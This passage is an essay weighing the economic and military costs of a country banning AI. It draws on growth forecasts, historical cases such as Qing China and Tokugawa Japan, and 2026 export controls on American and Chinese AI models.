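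Tax revenue shrinks along with income. If both governments in the 5% example collect 40% of income, one has 59 to spend and the other 106. Nurses and teachers would earn less in the poorer country, so its 59 would hire more of them than the same sum would in the richer one. But medicines, scanners and fuel sell at roughly world prices, and its government would have little more than half as much money to buy them.

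### What AI has added so far

The measured gains from AI are small. Furman (2026), a former chair of the White House Council of Economic Advisers, estimates in *The AI Boom’s Two Engines* that building data centers has raised US GDP by about 0.3%, or 0.6% including the effect of the accompanying stock market boom. These figures exclude productivity gains, and Furman calls the signs of those "debatable and not large."

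The 0.3% is a poor guide to what a country would lose by not using AI. It measures spending on buildings and machines, about three-quarters of which Furman assumes America imports. A country could ban AI in its own offices and still sell chips to data centers abroad, though its chip designers would want an exemption.

Most economists who have looked recently find that AI has done little so far to make workers more productive. At the Federal Reserve, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, judge the effect small and attribute the recent pickup in productivity to causes that predate generative AI. Frey (2026), in *AI Productivity Growth Won’t Match the Computer Revolution*, notes that headline productivity grew at an annual rate of 1.8% in late 2025, but only 0.2% over the year on a measure that excludes the effect of working people and machines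 harder. CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* reaches a similar conclusion. Brynjolfsson, whose payroll study found the gap in young people's employment, disagrees and thinks the gains have started to arrive, according to Ma (2026) in *One of Stanford’s original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*.

Furman is fairly optimistic. In *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？*, 冯 (2026) reports Furman's forecast that American productivity growth will rise from 1.5% to about 2.5% a year, well short of the 10% that some in Silicon Valley hope for. Furman thinks AI has added perhaps half a percentage point in total since 2019, and he suggests that only about a tenth of firms have worked out how to gain much from it.

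A forecast of one extra percentage point of growth a year corresponds to the 3% row in the table, where opting out costs 18% of income after twenty years.

### Why the forecasts differ by a factor of twenty

Korinek and colleagues give three scenarios for 2030 but don't assign them probabilities. Nearly all of the difference in GDP between the scenarios comes from three numbers: how much of the economy's work AI can do, how much of that work people give it, and how much it raises productivity on each task.

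| Scenario for 2030 | Work AI can do | Share of that done with AI | Gain per task (log) | GDP compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | 20% | 20% | 0.30 | +1.6% |
| Substantial | 30% | 40% | 0.45 | +8.3% |
| Extreme | 50% | 60% | 0.80 | +32% |

A log gain of 0.30 means 35% more output for the same effort, and 0.80 means 123% more. The effect on productivity is roughly the product of the three numbers, so moderate differences in each produce a large difference in the result. The extreme scenario is 2.5 times the modest one on the first number, 3 times on the second and 2.7 times on the third, which makes its productivity effect about 20 times as large.

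The same arithmetic explains why AI has done little for productivity so far. For mid-2026 the paper puts the first two numbers at 14% and 10%, so people use AI for 1.4% of the work. A gain of 0.30 to 0.45 on that work raises productivity by about half a percent, close to Furman's guess.

These scenarios cover only office and professional work, and they stop at 2030. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, ask what happens if machines can eventually do physical work too, including building more machines. Today a factory that doubles its machines without hiring anyone gets much less than double the output. If machines can replace the workers as well, that limit mostly disappears. In a version of their model with a fixed supply of land, long-run growth is

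g = a / (1 − α)

where a is the rate at which technology improves and α is the share of income that goes to everything a country can accumulate. Today that is mainly machines and buildings, and α is about 0.33. With technology improving by 1% a year and a constant population, growth is 1 / 0.67, or 1.5%. If robots can do all the work, α rises to about 0.95, because only land is left in fixed supply, and growth rises to 1 / 0.05, or 20%. A country that stayed at 2% through twenty years of that would end up with about 4% of the income it could have had. Trammell and Korinek also find that automating research alone, while production still needs people, may not set off such an explosion.

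Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, doubt that things could move so fast. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but think how fast people and organizations change will limit its effect on society. AI may find a drug in a week, but the clinical trials will still take years. If they are right, a country that opts out might lose only a few percent of its income in the first decade. They still don't recommend opting out. They see value in buying time, but object to treating the status quo as a goal in itself, citing resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers.

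Furman's extra percentage point of growth a year is probably a fair guide to the next few years, but it seems too low for the second decade, given how fast scores on the Remote Labor Index have been rising. In that case, a rich country that opted out would lose more than a fifth of the income it would otherwise have had by the late 2040s, and most of it if robots become good and cheap. Poor countries have less to lose at first, because fewer of their people do the kind of work AI does. *The Jagged Global Economy* compares jobs in 141 countries and finds those in Europe and Central Asia 50% more exposed to AI than those in Sub-Saharan Africa.

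### The permanent periphery

Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, thinks every country without a leading AI company is in danger. He makes the strong assumptions that AI keeps improving fast, American developers take most of the gains, and the result transforms the world economy. He writes mainly about the richer of these countries, such as Germany and Japan, because he thinks they are the most likely to wall off the industries that AI threatens.

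He grants that this might work for a long time. People would keep roughly the goods of 2026, with slow improvements, and would still find something to export. But their exports would buy a shrinking share of what the world makes, and the leading countries would need less and less from them. He calls the result the permanent periphery. He advises countries to secure access to American AI instead, for example by hosting its data centers, and to specialize in things AI companies can't do without, like chipmaking equipment or drug manufacturing.

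One objection is that open-weight models will keep everyone close to the frontier. Kapoor and colleagues expect highly capable models to stay widely available. Leicht is less sure, because training costs are rising and Chinese developers seem to be moving away from open releases. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) reports that the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power used for frontier AI, and that all fifty top-ranked models come from those two countries.

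Whoever is right about that, open models don't help a country that has opted out, because its rules would have to cover downloaded models too. If open models stay good, countries like Poland and Vietnam will stay within months of the United States, and the country that opted out will fall behind all of them. Cheap open models weaken Leicht's case for worrying about countries that merely lack frontier AI, but they increase the growth a country gives up by refusing AI altogether.

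A better argument for not depending on foreign AI is that another government can cut off access to it. In June 2026 the American government used its export-control powers to block access abroad to Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5. According to *Sovereign by necessity?*, companies that used the model through the big cloud platforms lost it at the same time. A country whose accountants could no longer work without such a model would have been in trouble. But it could protect itself by keeping a good open model installed, which costs far less than keeping AI out of its offices for twenty years.

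### Choosing a lower income

Voters could know all this and still prefer to opt out. In the 2% example their incomes keep rising, and rich countries already give up income for things they value more. Germans, for example, work about a quarter fewer hours a year than Americans. But they get free time in return, whereas people in a country without AI would give up income to keep working.

A stronger defense of opting out is that workers as a group may gain nothing from the growth. In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, GDP in 2030 is 32% higher than it would be without AI, but workers' share of income falls from 60% to 45%. Since 1.32 × 0.45 = 0.59, workers as a group earn about what they would have earned without AI (0.60). The whole gain goes to the owners of capital, many of whom are foreigners if the country imports its AI. Nearly one in five office and professional workers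 is unemployed in this scenario. A country that opted out would give up a quarter of the output it would have had with AI, but its workers as a group would lose almost nothing.

The open country could tax some of the extra 32% and share it out, which would leave everyone better off than a ban. This is harder when the profits arise abroad, but still possible. The average also covers workers with conflicting interests. In the same scenario, wages in office and professional jobs end up 11.5% lower than without AI, while wages in building, care, transport and other work that AI doesn't do end up 34% higher. A ban would protect accountants' wages, but electricians would lose that raise.

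In the modest scenario, AI adds 0.1 percentage points to the unemployment rate, so opting out would protect almost nobody. It would protect many workers only if AI turns out to be very powerful, which is also when opting out would sacrifice the most growth.

Kranz suggests that once AI makes countries much richer, voters may care less about extra output and more about its distribution, human control over important decisions and meaningful roles for people. That seems plausible for a country that has already become much richer, but a country that opts out now would make that choice at today's income.

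*A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) cites work by Acemoglu and Lensman showing that gradual adoption of a powerful technology can be best for society when its harms are uncertain and the firms adopting it don't bear all of them. This supports adopting the technology slowly and learning along the way, which is hard to do without adopting any of it.

A country without AI could still import goods that others make with it, and many would get cheaper. But how much it could buy would depend on how well the prices of its exports held up against those of its imports. Suppose it sells tables at $400 and imports tractors at $40,000, so a tractor costs 100 tables. If AI halves the world price of tables but cuts the price of tractors by only a tenth, a tractor costs 180 tables. Things that AI can't make cheaper, such as a week in Venice, would hold their value much better, so opting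 out would hurt Italy less than it would hurt a country that sells software.

### Whether voters would hold to it

Voters might well choose to opt out. Leicht told ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast, that two or three years of unemployment at 8% or 9% would be politically unsustainable, even if the economy ended up better off. He thinks job losses among junior office workers would provoke an especially strong backlash, because so many people have children who hope for such a career.

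Sticking with the choice to opt out is harder than making it. The Amish have lived with strict limits on technology for more than a century, and well over three-quarters of their children choose to join the church as adults. But those who dislike the rules can leave for the next town, and the Amish can use hospitals built by the rich country around them. Germany's exit from nuclear power may be a closer comparison for a whole country. The exit had broad support in 2011, but by the time the last three reactors closed in April 2023, after a jump in energy prices, most Germans polled opposed closing them.

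People would notice the cost of opting out in much the same way. They would see which services their cousins abroad could afford, and see doctors and engineers leaving. They would be less likely to notice the jobs they had kept. As the gap with other countries widened, the pressure to reopen would therefore grow, but reopening would also become more painful.

### The price of coming back late

A country that opens up late has some advantages. The models would be better and cheaper, other countries would have made the early mistakes, and poor countries that open up can grow very fast by copying. Suppose the country in the first example opens up after ten years, with 75% of the income it could have had. If it then grows by 8% a year while others grow by 5%, it catches up in about ten years. Japan and South Korea grew about that fast in their best decades.

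Leicht doubts that a country like Germany could do the same. Japan and South Korea were young, poor and ambitious when they sheltered their industries, and they were already growing faster than the rest of the world. Today's rich countries are aging, and by the time they reopened their markets, the rest of the world would have grown faster than they had.

A country that opted out and later changed its mind could subscribe to a model quickly, but its firms would need years to learn how to use it. Furman says some firms are now less productive because they have hired people to experiment with AI and haven't yet learned to use it. Economists call this pattern the J-curve because productivity falls before it rises. A country that started late would go through the fall while its competitors were already well into the gains. If it also wanted its own frontier model, waiting would have made that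 more expensive. Leicht told the podcast host Tom Reed in June 2026 that a group of allied countries could build one for about $500 billion over four years, and that each six months of delay would add roughly $100 billion.

In a country that opts out, job losses that open economies spread over a decade would come within a few years. In Leicht's example, a government locks its labor market and holds unemployment at 5% for another year or two, until its firms go under and unemployment jumps to 15%. He thinks Germany's carmakers show how this happens, because strong job protection kept people building slightly better versions of the old cars but could not save them once electric cars were better and cheaper.

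The people the policy had protected would be in the worst position. A bookkeeper who got the accounting firm's junior post in 2027, at 23, would be 33 when the country reopened. She would have ten years' experience in work that AI did for $1, and she would be looking for a new career at the same time as everyone else in her profession.

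## What opting out would cost in military strength

A country whose voters accept a lower income to avoid AI still cannot decide how stronger countries will treat it. According to the military argument against opting out, armed forces draw much of their strength from how well the whole economy uses new technology. Rival countries will adopt AI, so a country that abstains will fall behind them, and sooner or later one of them will take advantage.

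Slower growth alone would cause some of this weakness. A country with 56% of its neighbor's income, like the one in the 2% example, would have to spend about 5.4% of its income on defense (3 / 0.56) to match a neighbor that spends 3%.

### How a civilian technology reaches the army

*Engines of Power* (Ding and Dafoe 2021) supports the first step with a history of electricity. The paper classes electricity, the steam engine and the computer as general-purpose technologies. Such a technology keeps improving, comes to be used almost everywhere, and brings its full benefits only when people redesign other things around it. Factory owners who replaced their steam engine with an electric motor saved very little energy. The big gains came later, when they gave each machine its own motor.

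Electricity spread through armies and navies piecemeal over decades, in searchlights for forts, wireless for fleets, motors for submarines and electrical aiming for guns. It also made the factories that supplied them more productive. Ding and Dafoe compare Britain with Russia, whose forces pioneered electronic countermeasures in combat in 1904. Russia still could not take full advantage of electrification because it had too little electrical talent, industry and infrastructure. Its electricity output per person did not reach Britain's 1910 level until 1930. Russia kept pace much better with submarines, a narrower technology, so its navy was not slow to adopt every new technology.

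Other political scientists expect weaker armies to catch up quickly. Private companies develop general-purpose technologies and sell them widely, and a newcomer can start without the budget an aircraft carrier requires. This view fits open-weight models, which any defense ministry can download, better than it fit power stations. But this helps only countries that let people use the technology. If these political scientists are right, a country that opted out would still fall behind, but it could recover faster after changing its mind, and exempting its army would help more.

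Ding and Dafoe's evidence also suggests that the harm would not come soon. If AI spreads through armed forces as slowly as electricity did, a country that opted out in 2027 might see little military effect for ten years. The delay would probably be shorter for AI because a new model needs no new wiring, but armies still take years to buy equipment and retrain people.

### Whether rivals would hold back

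Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, describes two barely controlled AI races, one among a handful of companies and one between the United States and China, with little sign of an arms control agreement. He wants an agreement modeled on Cold War détente, and the two governments have taken small steps toward one. They had already agreed to keep humans in control of decisions about nuclear weapons, and in September 2026 they set up a dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents with advanced AI, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026).

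Agreements like these limit what a few commanders may do with AI, but not how much any country's shipyards or software companies use it. According to Ding and Dafoe, much of the military advantage comes from civilian industry.

For most countries, the rival that matters is a neighbor, which may also be behind in AI. A European country that opted out might fall behind Russia more slowly than behind the United States, because American AI companies do not serve Russia and Russia's own models are weak. But Russia can download Chinese open-weight models, which the European country would have forbidden its own firms to download.

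### Qing China and Tokugawa Japan

People who make the military argument often cite two Asian governments that restricted foreign trade and later faced Western warships. From 1757 the Qing court let Western ships trade at only one port, Canton, and only through licensed Chinese merchants. Britain bought large amounts of tea there and paid for much of it by selling opium, which was illegal in China. In 1839 an imperial commissioner, Lin Zexu, destroyed more than 20,000 chests of opium, and Britain sent a fleet.

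Britain fought on the far side of the world with roughly 20,000 soldiers and sailors, against a Chinese army of about 800,000 on paper. Many Chinese soldiers carried matchlock muskets, which European armies had given up around 1700. The Nemesis, an iron steamship, could tow sailing warships up rivers. In 1842 the British blocked the Grand Canal, which carried grain to Beijing, and the court made peace.

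Japan's restrictions were much stricter and lasted much longer. In the 1630s the Tokugawa shoguns forbade Japanese people to travel abroad and expelled the Portuguese. From then on the only Europeans who could trade were a few Dutch merchants, soon confined to a small artificial island at Nagasaki. In 1808 a British frigate sailed into Nagasaki's harbor and demanded supplies. The garrison was far below strength, so the magistrate gave in. He then killed himself. After China's defeat the shogunate softened its standing order to fire on foreign ships. In 1853 Commodore Matthew Perry brought four American warships, two of them steamers, near Edo (now Tokyo). He came back the next year with more ships, and Japan opened two ports without a fight.

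China and Japan then lost control of their tariffs. Treaties held China's import duties to about 5%, and China did not regain the right to set its own until around 1930. Japan accepted similar terms in 1858 and 1866 and regained full control in 1911. A government that wants to protect its workers with a tariff has to be strong enough to stop other countries from forcing it to lower the tariff.

Historians disagree about how far the trade limits caused the weakness. China was never closed, and the trade at Canton grew for decades. Tonio Andrade puts more weight on peace, since the Qing fought few serious wars in the eighty years before 1839, while European armies kept fighting each other and improving. Kenneth Pomeranz traces much of Britain's industrial lead to convenient coal and to land in the Americas, neither of which China would have gained by opening more ports. Japanese gunsmiths copied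 Portuguese guns soon after first seeing them in 1543, and the country had plenty by 1600. The shoguns then let their armies run down largely because they had no one to fight. Openness did not protect Bengal, whose rulers let European companies trade there until one of them conquered it.

These doubts weaken the military case against an ordinary trade barrier, since a country that kept out American models and used its own would not resemble Qing China very closely. They do much less to weaken the case against opting out, because a country that opts out creates the technological gap directly through its ban.

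Japan's experience suggests that stronger powers may leave a weak country alone for a long time if they are far away, change slowly and want little from it. By the 1850s, Americans wanted coal for their steamships and help for shipwrecked whalers, and steam had made the trip easier. Japan recovered. It adopted foreign technology, went through a short civil war, and beat China in 1895 and Russia in 1905. It is the best historical example of a country catching up after a late start, although it took four decades.

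Weak countries aren't always attacked, either. North Korea is far poorer than South Korea, but nobody has invaded it since the Korean War, because it has China next door and now nuclear weapons. Costa Rica abolished its army in 1948 and has managed without one. The last step of the argument is strongest for a country that has something a stronger power wants and no way to deter it. According to the summary of Leicht's interview with Reed, the dominant AI power might want a country's land, a military base or a natural resource. A country without economic leverage could do very little about it.

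### An exemption for the armed forces

Banning AI in offices while letting the army use it would partly work. A defense ministry could run an open-weight model on its own closed network to translate intercepted messages, sort drone footage or plan fuel deliveries, and it could buy drones abroad with AI already installed. Governments have also built single weapons without a strong economy. China tested an atomic bomb in 1964, when it was one of the poorest countries in the world. But a bomb is the kind of narrow technology that Ding and Dafoe contrast with electricity, and a state can concentrate its best people on it.

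Qing China tried importing only military technology. During the Opium War, Lin Zexu bought a large Western merchant ship, the Cambridge, and armed it. He had no sailors trained to handle it, so it sat at anchor until the British captured it and blew it up. From the 1860s the Qing built modern arsenals and shipyards, and later they bought two battleships from Germany. Japan beat this fleet in 1894 with a navy that was also largely foreign-built, so buying abroad was not the main problem. China's fleet had added no major ships since 1888 and went into battle short of explosive shells, because the government and economy behind it could not keep it supplied.

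If a country opted out, its army's recruits and reservists would arrive without ever having used AI at work. Ding and Dafoe argue that a country gains more from a general-purpose technology by spreading knowledge of it widely than by deepening the knowledge of a few specialists. They credit American universities with much of the country's lead in using computers. The army would also have to work out for itself how to reorganize around AI, as the factory owners did with their motors, because no local company could show it how.

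The army would also pay more for AI. Suppose a national computing center, with engineers to adapt the models, costs $1 billion a year regardless of who uses it. If civilian firms took and paid for 90% of its capacity, the army would pay $100 million. In a country that has banned civilian use, the army would pay the full $1 billion. The Jones Act, which Congress passed partly so that the armed forces would have ships in wartime, similarly left a shrinking fleet and very expensive shipyards because few other customers want what the yards build.

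The government would then have to decide how far the exemption extends. An army needs missiles, and the missile maker needs software, castings and machine tools from hundreds of smaller companies. If only soldiers were exempt, these suppliers would remain slow and expensive. Exempting all the suppliers too would cover a good deal of manufacturing and software, and other firms would look for defense contracts to qualify, as a furniture maker could by selling beds to the army.

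A rule that reserved only some jobs for people would do far less military harm. Requiring people to match all the country's invoices, for example, would raise businesses' costs but probably wouldn't weaken the military. Reserving software jobs would do more harm, because software is the civilian skill that a modern army most needs. It is also where voters have the most reason to want a shield, since the evidence of lost junior jobs is strongest there.

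### Hospitals, banks and cyberattacks

An exemption for soldiers also leaves out much of what a country has to defend. Civilians maintain the software that hospitals, banks and water companies run on, and foreign attackers can search it for flaws with AI that those civilians are not allowed to use.

On June 12, 2026, this worry led the US government to restrict access to two Anthropic models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. They have the same underlying abilities, but Fable has more safeguards and Anthropic sells it to the general public. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order barred all foreign nationals from both models, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic switched the models off for everyone to be sure of complying. It believed the government was worried that users could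 bypass Fable's safeguards and use it to find security flaws. It replied that the flaws found in a demonstration of this were minor and already known, that other public models could find them, and that defenders use the same ability every day.

The government restored Americans' access first. More than 100 American companies and federal agencies regained Mythos in late June, days before the controls ended (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). If Anthropic was right about the other models, foreign defenders probably lost little in that time. But a country that opted out would put its own hospitals and banks in a worse position, because its law would deny them the other models too, and for years.

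A country that bans foreign AI could exempt security work, which employs few people. But once a flaw is found, somebody has to write, test and install the repair. Suppose an AI scan finds 400 flaws in a hospital's software and programmers, working by hand, repair two a day. The last flaw stays open for 200 working days. If the programmers may also use AI for the repairs, the exemption covers much of the software work that the ban was meant to protect.

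### Living under an ally's protection

A country could instead leave its defense to an ally that does use AI. Iceland has never had a standing army. It joined NATO in 1949 and hosted American forces at Keflavik until 2006. In the 1970s it protected its fishing industry from Britain, another NATO member, by extending its fishing limits to 200 miles and shutting out British trawlers. Its coast guard cut the trawlers' nets, the Royal Navy sent frigates, and Iceland threatened to close the base. Britain gave way in 1976 because Iceland's allies needed the base to watch Soviet submarines. Few countries that might want to opt out of AI have anything as useful to offer an ally.

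The United States is the protector with the most AI, and its companies would lose the most sales if a rich ally opted out. It has already threatened 100% tariffs over taxes of a few percent, so it might well make lifting the ban a condition of its protection. Leicht told Reed that if allied countries tried to build their own frontier model, the United States could retaliate in unrelated areas, such as intelligence sharing or Ukraine. It could do the same to an ally that banned AI.

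Allies can also ask a country to spend more, as in 2025, when NATO members agreed under American pressure to raise spending on defense and related needs to 5% of GDP by 2035. A slow-growing country could meet that percentage and still contribute less each year than its neighbors. Its forces would also be harder to work with if allied staffs planned operations in minutes with AI and had to wait for it to plan by hand. Leicht worries that middle powers could become "sufficiently useless allies" by, among other things, closing their markets to American models instead of supplying something the American AI industry needs.

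### When the supplier cuts off access

A country that relies on foreign AI can also lose access to it if the supplier's government restricts exports, as the June order showed. Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026) reports that the controls ended on June 30, only after Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, cooperate on rules for future models and report malicious activity. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls. OpenAI had also limited its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at the US government's request. Some European lawmakers called Washington's power over access a "kill switch." A guide for companies by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, describes the order as an escalation in American export controls and tells AI developers and their customers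 to consider checking users' nationality.

A company can also decide on its own to refuse a customer. Bove reports that earlier in 2026 the Pentagon declared Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let its models be used for surveillance or autonomous warfare. The Pentagon could turn to other American developers, but a defense ministry in a country without an AI industry would have to find another foreign supplier.

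Donald Trump has since threatened to keep the data centers at home as well, saying on November 20 that he would stop US companies from building them abroad or put a "tremendous tax" on those that did. He said that China would otherwise take all the data centers, and he named a project in Finland that he would not allow, according to Mollman (2026), in *Trump threatens massive tax on US companies building data centers overseas*. Bragg (2026), in *Trump floats major tax on U.S. companies constructing data centers overseas*, points out that only Congress can impose federal taxes and that Trump had not discussed the idea with his own officials. The threat may come to nothing, but it still undercuts Leicht's advice that countries should secure access to American AI by hosting its data centers.

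On October 16, China's government proposed similar export controls on 23 AI technologies. People abroad could still use Chinese models over the internet, but Chinese companies would need permission to install restricted models on servers overseas. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the draft would ban exporting the core technology of AI agents that serve national defense. *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (荣, 2026) reports that a model would be restricted if it took at least 10²⁶ calculations to train, has at least 2 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model), or ranks among the world's ten best.

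China's proposed licensing rules exempt technology that is already public. DeepSeek's V4-Pro is in the top ten, but its developer has published the files, so anyone can keep using them. Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 is closed and over the size threshold, so a foreign ministry would need a Chinese license to run it on its own servers. A country with strict data localization rules could therefore have trouble with both American and Chinese suppliers, because it wants the model to run on its own soil. Trump has threatened to tax that arrangement, and China has proposed to require licenses for it.

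Almost no country can build a frontier model at home. Ferguson notes that the best model from Mistral, the leading European developer, ranked 114th on one leaderboard in mid-2026. Leicht estimates that an allied project would need American coding agents to get started and about three million of Nvidia's advanced Blackwell-class chips, and the American government could withhold both.

A country could guard against much of the danger without giving up foreign AI. Its government can store copies of good open-weight models, sign contracts with suppliers in more than one country, and make sure some people can still do the essential work by hand. The US Naval Academy did something similar in 2015, when it resumed teaching navigation by the stars in case an enemy disabled GPS, while the Navy kept using GPS.
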